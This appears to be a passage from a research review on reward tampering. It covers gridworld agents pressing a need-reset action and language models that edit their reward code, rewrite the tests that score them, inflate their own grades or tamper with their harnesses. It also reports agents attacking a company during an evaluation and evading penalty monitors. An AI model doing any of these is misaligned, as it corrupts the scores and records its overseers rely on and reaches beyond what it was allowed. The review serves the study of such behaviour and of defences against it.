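The failing agents picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%, and their episodes usually ran close to the time limit. When Metoyer replayed the trained policies, they collected 93% to 96% of the maximum intrinsic reward, but their total return was less than half of what solving the task would have given them. Someone analyzing the best policy for this reward would therefore have predicted that the agents would tamper a little and finish the task.

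### Charging for each press

Metoyer tested only one remedy, which was to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every press. These runs used DoorKey with slow-growing needs and normalisation on.

| Cost per press | Solved | Late steps spent pressing | Typical late episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
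| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 steps |

On the simplified grid, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty for pressing exceeds about 0.011, just above the 0.01 in the table. At a penalty of 0.1, every PPO run solved the task, although Metoyer had predicted that PPO would keep tampering and fail. The agents learned more slowly than without the reset action, and in 7 of the 20 runs they still pressed at least once per episode on average.

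A penalty works only if the designer knows which action is tampering, so it is closer to REALab's Seek-Avoid approver, which discouraged a known form of tampering, than to decoupled approval. Metoyer trained no myopic or decoupled agents. Myopia alone would probably not help here, because the agent gets the reward on the same step as the press.

### A reward found by search

Metoyer designed the needs in the first study. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether an automated search would find an intrinsic reward that avoids the problem.

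Each candidate reward had four needs, which the agent could relieve by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, or changing a door or opening a box. Each need had a weight, an amount of relief and a rate of growth, so 12 numbers defined each candidate. Random search and CMA-ES each tried 120 candidates, with CMA-ES shifting its sampling towards those that had done well. Metoyer scored each candidate by training new agents with it on DoorKey and on another task with a key and a door, and measuring their average success rate over all of training.

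The reward function selected from the CMA-ES search gives reward for the first pickup, the first drop and the first door or box change of each episode, and only its need for new views builds up again after being met. It also helped on a larger version of KeyCorridor that the search had not used, where agents had an average success rate of 0.457 over training, compared with 0.004 for agents with only the task reward. Metoyer's hand-designed reward did better, at 0.768, but on that task it specifically rewarded picking up the key and opening the locked door.

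Metoyer then trained new agents on DoorKey with the selected reward, with and without the reset action. Metoyer predicted that learning would collapse with the action, since using it at the start would give a reward of 0.64. With the reset action, solved runs fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20, and the average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136. Agents with only the task reward averaged 0.286 in a separate set of runs, so the selected reward seems to have been worse than no added reward when agents could reset it.

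Metoyer concludes that a search can select only against failures that occur in its own environments, and recommends that designers include any exploit they can anticipate. Because the search did not include the reset action, the result does not show whether including it would lead to a more resistant reward.

### Whether the agents learned to tamper

In the second study, agents with the reset action failed at the task, but they used that action on 7.9% of steps in the last tenth of training, less than the 14.3% expected from choosing at random among the seven actions.

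Metoyer planned to call the behavior "wireheading-like" if agents did clearly worse than with the task reward alone and usually pressed more than once per episode. The agents met both conditions, typically pressing 46 to 48 times per episode. But a random policy would press about 91 times in a 640-step episode, so Metoyer accepts that the press count is weak evidence. Metoyer is also cautious in the first preprint, preferring to say that the agents fail to learn the task, behave almost randomly, and press at a rate that depends on how fast their needs grow, rather than that "PPO learns to tamper."

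As with corruption in REALab, the number of presses is hard to interpret without a baseline. Agents without a reset action are a poor baseline, because most of them learned the task and stopped wasting steps on an action that does nothing. Agents that failed for another reason are a better one. With normalisation off and only the task reward, no agent solved DoorKey, and these agents pressed the useless action at about the random rate. In the corresponding agents with a reset action, the reset lowered the rate to 9.6% when their needs grew slowly and raised it to 18.9% when they grew quickly.

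Pressing was more common early in training. After 200,000 training steps with normalisation on, agents pressed on 25% of steps if their needs grew slowly and on 71% if their needs grew quickly. These rates later fell to 6.1% and 27.0%. In Uesato and colleagues' terms, this looks like an incentive to tamper in single updates that did not lead training to a policy devoted to tampering. Pressing also did not usually replace a skill the agents already had. In 77 of the 80 DoorKey runs with the reset action, the agent reached the goal at least once but failed in the end. The agent had begun to learn the task before its success declined in only 7 of those 77 runs.

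Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent that acts almost at random presses often enough to keep its needs low, so it already collects nearly all the intrinsic reward. Further training then mostly adjusts when it presses, and the small, frequent intrinsic rewards obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal. Metoyer notes a similar case in which Burda and colleagues gave a curiosity-driven agent a television whose channel it could change. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents still learned the task.

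The effect of the charge leaves the question open. Agents may have stopped pressing because it was no longer worthwhile, as expected if they had an incentive to tamper. But the charge would also have made presses rare enough for the needs to build up again, so that picking up the key and opening the door again brought a clear reward.

One relevant measure comes from MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They ask how much better one can predict a policy's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal, with some level of competence, than by assuming that it acts at random. For a choice among n actions, the score is

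the largest average of log π_goal(action) − log(1/n)

where π_goal ranges over policies that pursue the goal more or less competently. A mouse that can turn left or right and always goes towards the cheese scores log 2, or about 0.69. One that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

Neither of Metoyer's preprints uses this measure, but the randomness of the policies sets an upper limit on it. No assumed goal can predict a policy better than the policy's own probabilities do, so the score per step can't exceed log n minus the policy's entropy, where n is the number of actions. With seven actions, log n is 1.95. In the DoorKey runs with the reset action, the median entropy in each setting was between 1.84 and 1.94, which limits the score to about 5% of its maximum for any goal, including keeping needs low. The limit is about 22% for the agents with the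 searched reward. These policies were therefore only weakly directed at any goal. The reset action could still be at fault, because an agent that can satisfy its needs by acting at random has no reason to become less random.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a test that bears more directly on incentives. A system counts as trying to influence something only if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A trained network with fixed parameters will not adapt, so the test applies to the training process. The experimenter changes what an action does, trains again and checks whether the policy changes. Metoyer's comparison of two growth rates is a partial version of this test. When need grew faster, each press had more of it to relieve, and agents pressed more. This suggests that training responded to what pressing achieved, but it doesn't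 show that the response caused the task failure.

Because the agents can observe their own needs, a simpler check is to show a trained policy the same view twice, once with high needs and once with low needs, and compare how likely it is to press the reset. A policy that has learned to use the reset for relief should press it more when its needs are high. Metoyer released the trained policies from the first preprint but does not report this comparison.

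To find out why the agents failed, an experimenter could train them in pairs. The first agent has a working reset action. Whenever it uses that action, the second agent's needs also go to zero, but the second agent's own reset action does nothing. The second agent therefore receives a similarly disrupted reward that it can't control. If it also fails to learn DoorKey, the disruption is enough to explain the failure. If it learns the task, control over the reset must have contributed.

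## Language models that can change their own scoring

The agents in REALab and most of the gridworlds had to discover tampering by chance before training could reinforce it. A language model has already read a lot about code, tests and grading, so it may try to change its score without ever having been rewarded for doing so. Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, looked for this behavior in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*.

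"Sycophancy to Subterfuge: Investigating Reward Tampering in Language Models" describes an experiment in which versions of Anthropic's assistant Claude were trained on a series of tasks with flawed scoring, each allowing a more serious exploit than the one before. Early on, the model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's politics. Later, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work counted as finished. The last environment, which was never used for training, gave the model access to the code that computed its own reward. After training on the earlier tasks, the model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), and in 7 of those it also changed tests that might have exposed the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials.

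Retraining the model not to game the early tasks made reward tampering rarer but did not eliminate it, and adding training for harmless behavior did not prevent it. No update had rewarded the model for editing its reward code, so the edits must have come from generalisation, which Uesato and colleagues' two definitions of incentives do not rule out. A method that removes the incentive in one environment may therefore leave tampering that a model has learned in another. The curriculum was artificial, so 0.14% is not an estimate of how often ordinary training would lead to tampering.

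### Tests that the model writes for its own code

In the test-writing task that Farquhar and colleagues used for MONA, the model can influence its own score during training. Gemini 1.5 Flash receives a programming problem described in words and writes ten tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give. It then writes the program, which is scored on those tests.

A frozen copy of the same model rates the tests. A test gets full marks if its input is legitimate and its expected output is right, and 0.3 if only one of these is true. The rating does not depend on how much of the problem the tests cover, so ten correct but very easy tests get full marks.

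The reward sizes suggest why an ordinary learner would write easy tests. The rating of the tests is worth at most about 0.1, while passing them is worth up to 1. The program also loses 0.002 per character, so a 300-character program loses 0.6 and a 100-character program loses 0.2. Easy tests can raise the later reward because the program passes more of them and can be shorter.

Gemini was already too good at these problems for training to improve it, so Farquhar and colleagues told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. They acknowledge that this affects exploration in subtle ways. Without that instruction, ordinary reinforcement learning still taught the model to exploit the tests. MONA did not, but it also taught the model nothing new.

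Over ten runs of each method, the ordinarily trained models earned more observed reward than the MONA models, but their programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests, where the MONA models' programs did better. Models under both methods tried out easy tests during training, so a failure to discover the exploit does not explain MONA's success. Farquhar and colleagues present the results as learning curves rather than as a single rate of tampering.

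This is a borderline case of tampering, because every test is correct and nothing falsifies the result. The model writes easy tests in one step and benefits from them in the next, so myopia is enough to remove the incentive. MONA does not stop the model from writing a program that fits the visible tests without solving the problem, since that raises the reward within the second step. If a designer asked for the tests and the program in a single response, easy tests would also raise the reward immediately, and myopia would no longer help.

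### Self-assigned grades

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied a case where a model receives the reward for tampering in the same step as it tampers. They trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. The summaries were scored with ROUGE, which measures how much their wording overlaps with a reference summary.

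The experiment had three conditions. In the control condition, the model only answered, and its reward was the external score. In the "Honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the reward ignored the grade. In the "Selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward. The last two conditions used identical prompts, so a difference between them shows the effect of letting the grade set the reward.

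Africa and Ting first proved that inflating the grade is the best policy when the model can always give itself a grade of 1 and honest work earns at most r, which is less than 1. Inflating the grade beats honest work by at least 1 − r for any discount factor, including zero, so a myopic learner has the same incentive.

When Llama set its own rewards, its reward on the summarisation task rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 for the control model. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. In the Selfgrade condition, grade inflation reached about 0.92 for summaries but only about 0.20 for film reviews. In the Honest condition, it was still about 0.55 for summaries but near zero or negative for the other tasks.

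As with accidental contact in REALab, the comparison condition helps estimate how much of the effect comes from the incentive. Subtracting its 0.55 from 0.92 leaves about 0.37, and some of that probably reflects worse summaries rather than higher grades. The 0.55 may also overstate the model's overconfidence, because a good summary gets a low ROUGE score if its wording differs from the reference. A model that fairly rates such a summary as decent will appear to inflate its grade.

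Ignoring the grade removes the incentive to inflate it, but doesn't teach the model to grade accurately. This follows from the same mathematics as decoupled approval, although Africa and Ting do not make the connection. In the Honest condition, the reward depends on the answer and not on the grade that follows it. The score function for the grade has mean zero, so the expected update through the grade is zero. Training therefore leaves any overconfidence unchanged, apart from side effects of learning to answer.

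Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat task success and grade inflation as additive sources of reward. Because correct answers earned no reward in that condition, a simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do the arithmetic and training did not remove that ability.

Africa and Ting call their remedy decoupling, but it replaces the self-grade with the true score instead of sampling a separate query. It therefore requires the external evaluation that self-grading would make unnecessary. They also warn that a more capable model might inflate grades that don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether its developers deploy it.

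### Write access to the evaluator

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, the reward came from an external program that the model could change. Phi-4-mini (about 4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B (about 3 billion) were trained on medium and hard programming problems. A response earned 0.5 if its code compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The prompt did not ask the models to replace the tests, but their responses could.

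The training method, GRPO, samples several responses to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. From the first step, both models tried to rewrite the tests, but their own solutions usually failed the rewritten tests too. After about ten steps, they mostly returned to solving the problems. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time in a way that always succeeded. The same three phases appeared in five runs of each model.

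The models' return to tampering depended on how often their honest responses solved the problem. An honest response that compiles and has a 15% chance of solving the problem earns 0.5 + 3 × 0.15 = 0.95 on average, while a successful rewrite earns 3.5. At a success rate of 80%, the difference would shrink from 2.55 to 0.6. When the problems were easier, Phi kept solving them and never went back to rewriting, but Llama did. When the researchers limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update, both models returned to tampering sooner.

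The researchers then measured how often each trained model rewrote the tests when it had access, and how often it solved problems when it did not.

| Training condition | Phi: rewrote tests | Phi: solved problem | Llama: rewrote tests | Llama: solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No write access | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Write access, no remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Suppressing "shortcut" activity while generating | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
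| Subtracting a penalty for "shortcut" activity | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a judge model | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Scaling down rewards for "shortcut" activity | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

The models trained without write access are the counterpart of REALab's non-embedded agents. They rewrote tests in only 2% to 3% of cases even when they could, so nearly all the tampering by the other models came from training with access. The best remedy removed most of that tampering but still left rates about eight to ten times as high as those of the models trained without access. It gave similar results on two newer models, reducing the rate from 79.0% to 18.1% on Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% on Qwen3-8B.

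The "shortcut" remedies use the model's internal activity. The researchers collected pairs of sentences that differed in whether the speaker took an easy, illegitimate route, and computed the average difference in the model's activity between the two versions. They then lowered the reward of responses with unusually high activity in that direction. The method needs no labelled examples of rewritten tests, but several of the sentences are about exploiting a metric or an evaluator, so the designers had already specified roughly what to detect.

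According to the paper, the method measures the "shortcut" score at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Taken literally, this would give every response to the same problem the same score, so the score could not separate honest responses from tampering ones. The description may be inaccurate, or the remedy may work by comparing problems instead of responses.

The judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, did almost as well with only a general instruction to flag apparent exploitation. Under either kind of penalty, the model still has a reason to find tampering that goes unpenalized, as the REALab agent did when it trained against a detector. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports the same problem in language models, where penalties stopped the exploits that a monitor detected but the models still learned the ones it missed. Training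 in *From Rebound to Remedy* lasted 200 steps, so its results don't show whether the models would eventually have evaded the penalties.

### Edits that persist across iterations

In those experiments, researchers made tampering possible so that they could study it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. They also made coordinated efforts over several days to get the evaluation's scorer to accept answers obtained by cheating. Greenblatt (2026) reported both in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, his summary of an inquiry by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research.

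In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for tampering in published runs of systems that rewrite their own harness, the program that manages a language model's tools, memory and sequence of steps. Such a system proposes a change to its harness, tests the new version, and keeps it if it scores well. The model's parameters need not change, so the paper's observations are of a search process rather than reinforcement learning.

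Wang and colleagues count an edit as tampering if it breaks any of seven obligations, such as keeping accurate records or staying within authorised access. Their example is an edit that replaces the recorded accuracy with a perfect score. An edit can count as tampering even if it doesn't raise the system's score, so the definition covers more than tampering with feedback.

A language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, searched the edits. The table shows how often it flagged an iteration and, where the ancestry could be traced, how many flagged edits remained in the best final version.

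| System | Iterations with a flagged edit | Flagged edits in the final best version |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | Not traceable |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 on average |
| DGM | 63.1% | 3.5 on average |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 on average |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 on average |

ScientistOne is a research system that edits its workspace but does not evolve its own harness. HyperAgents, DGM and ADAS do change their harnesses. In HyperAgents, 59% of the flagged edits affected evaluation. Flagged edits most often affected record-keeping in DGM and the code that runs each version in ADAS.

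These are one model's unconfirmed judgements. To measure Luna's accuracy, Wang and colleagues planted both tampering edits and matching harmless ones in real changes. Luna found 74.9% of the tampering edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. Another model from the same family wrote the planted edits, which might have made them easier for Luna to recognise.

Luna wrongly flags 6.3% of harmless edits, and one iteration may contain many edits. If Luna judged five harmless edits independently, it would flag at least one of them 28% of the time. False alarms could therefore account for much of the result for AFlow and ScientistOne, but they are less likely to explain rates of 60% to 85%. Luna also misses about a quarter of planted tampering, so the true rates could be higher in some systems. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of Luna's findings on real changes by hand.

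The more important finding for the theory is that some edits persisted. In HyperAgents and DGM, some flagged edits from the first ten iterations were still present in the best version after 80 to 100 iterations. This doesn't prove that selection favoured tampering, since an edit may last only because nothing removes it. But the persistence resembles the lasting effect of a displaced base block in REALab. It also makes Shah's reservation about lasting damage more concrete, because no reset restores the original harness between iterations.

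Wang and colleagues tested ways to find such edits but did not test ways to prevent them. They recommend evaluation channels that the system cannot alter, better records of where each result came from, and continuous auditing.

### What decoupled approval could do for language models

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a language model with decoupled approval as defined in 2020, which samples the taken action and the query action independently. MONA and the self-grading study come closest, but both score what the model produced. Whether decoupling would help therefore depends on how well its assumptions fit these settings.

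The learning rule mostly fits decoupled approval. GRPO and the method Africa and Ting used are both policy-gradient methods, so a shift that is the same for every query would still cancel in the basic update. GRPO also divides each score by the spread of scores in its group, so large corruption would shrink the useful part of the update. The cancellation would be only approximate, as with PPO in REALab.

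The assumption that corruption is the same for every query fits the self-grading and evaluator-access experiments much less well. In both, the tampering is part of the response being scored, and it raises only that response's score.

To see what this does to decoupling, imagine a version of the evaluator experiment in which the model samples two responses independently, runs one, and then learns from the score of the other. Suppose that a fraction p of its responses successfully rewrite the tests and that an honest response earns 0.95 on average. If the response it runs rewrites the tests, every query scores 3.5. If not, an honest query scores 0.95, but a query that contains a rewrite still scores 3.5, because the evaluator has to run the query to score it. Rewriting therefore has an average advantage of

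(1 − p) × (3.5 − 0.95) = 2.55 × (1 − p)

This is positive unless the model already rewrites the tests every time, so decoupled training would still favour tampering. The independent sample removes only the effect of one response on another's score.

Decoupling would fail in the self-grading experiment because every score comes from the model itself, so there is no true feedback for a decoupled learner to recover.

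Decoupled approval also relies on an accurate approver. In ordinary chatbot training, people or other models score responses, and the text of a response can sway them. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a related weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a model learns from people's preferences between responses. The model being trained can influence the preference data so that training amplifies undesired behavior. Existing remedies did not fully solve this without making responses worse. The second, independently sampled response used in decoupled approval would come from the same model and could influence the reader in the same way.

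The settings therefore call for different remedies.

| What the model can change | When it benefits | Would myopia help? | Would an independent query help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for its later code | On the next step | Yes | Not needed |
| Its own grade | Immediately | No | No, because no true score exists |
| The evaluator, within the response it scores | Immediately | No | No, if scoring runs the response |
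| A scoring file that affects every proposal | Immediately and later | Only for later benefits | Yes, if some true feedback remains |

The last row most closely matches the 2020 analysis and resembles Shah's example of an assistant that can rewrite its file of user ratings. Decoupling could help a language model in that position if the approver read each queried command without running it.

Self-improving systems would need a different form of decoupled approval, because they select whole programs instead of updating a policy by gradients. A designer could test each version of the program under the harness from another, randomly chosen version. A harness edit that added the same amount to every score would then help all versions equally on average, not just the version that introduced it. An edit that gave everything a perfect score would still hide which versions were better. Keeping the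 evaluator outside the part of the system that changes, where possible, would be simpler and would also protect against this second kind of edit.
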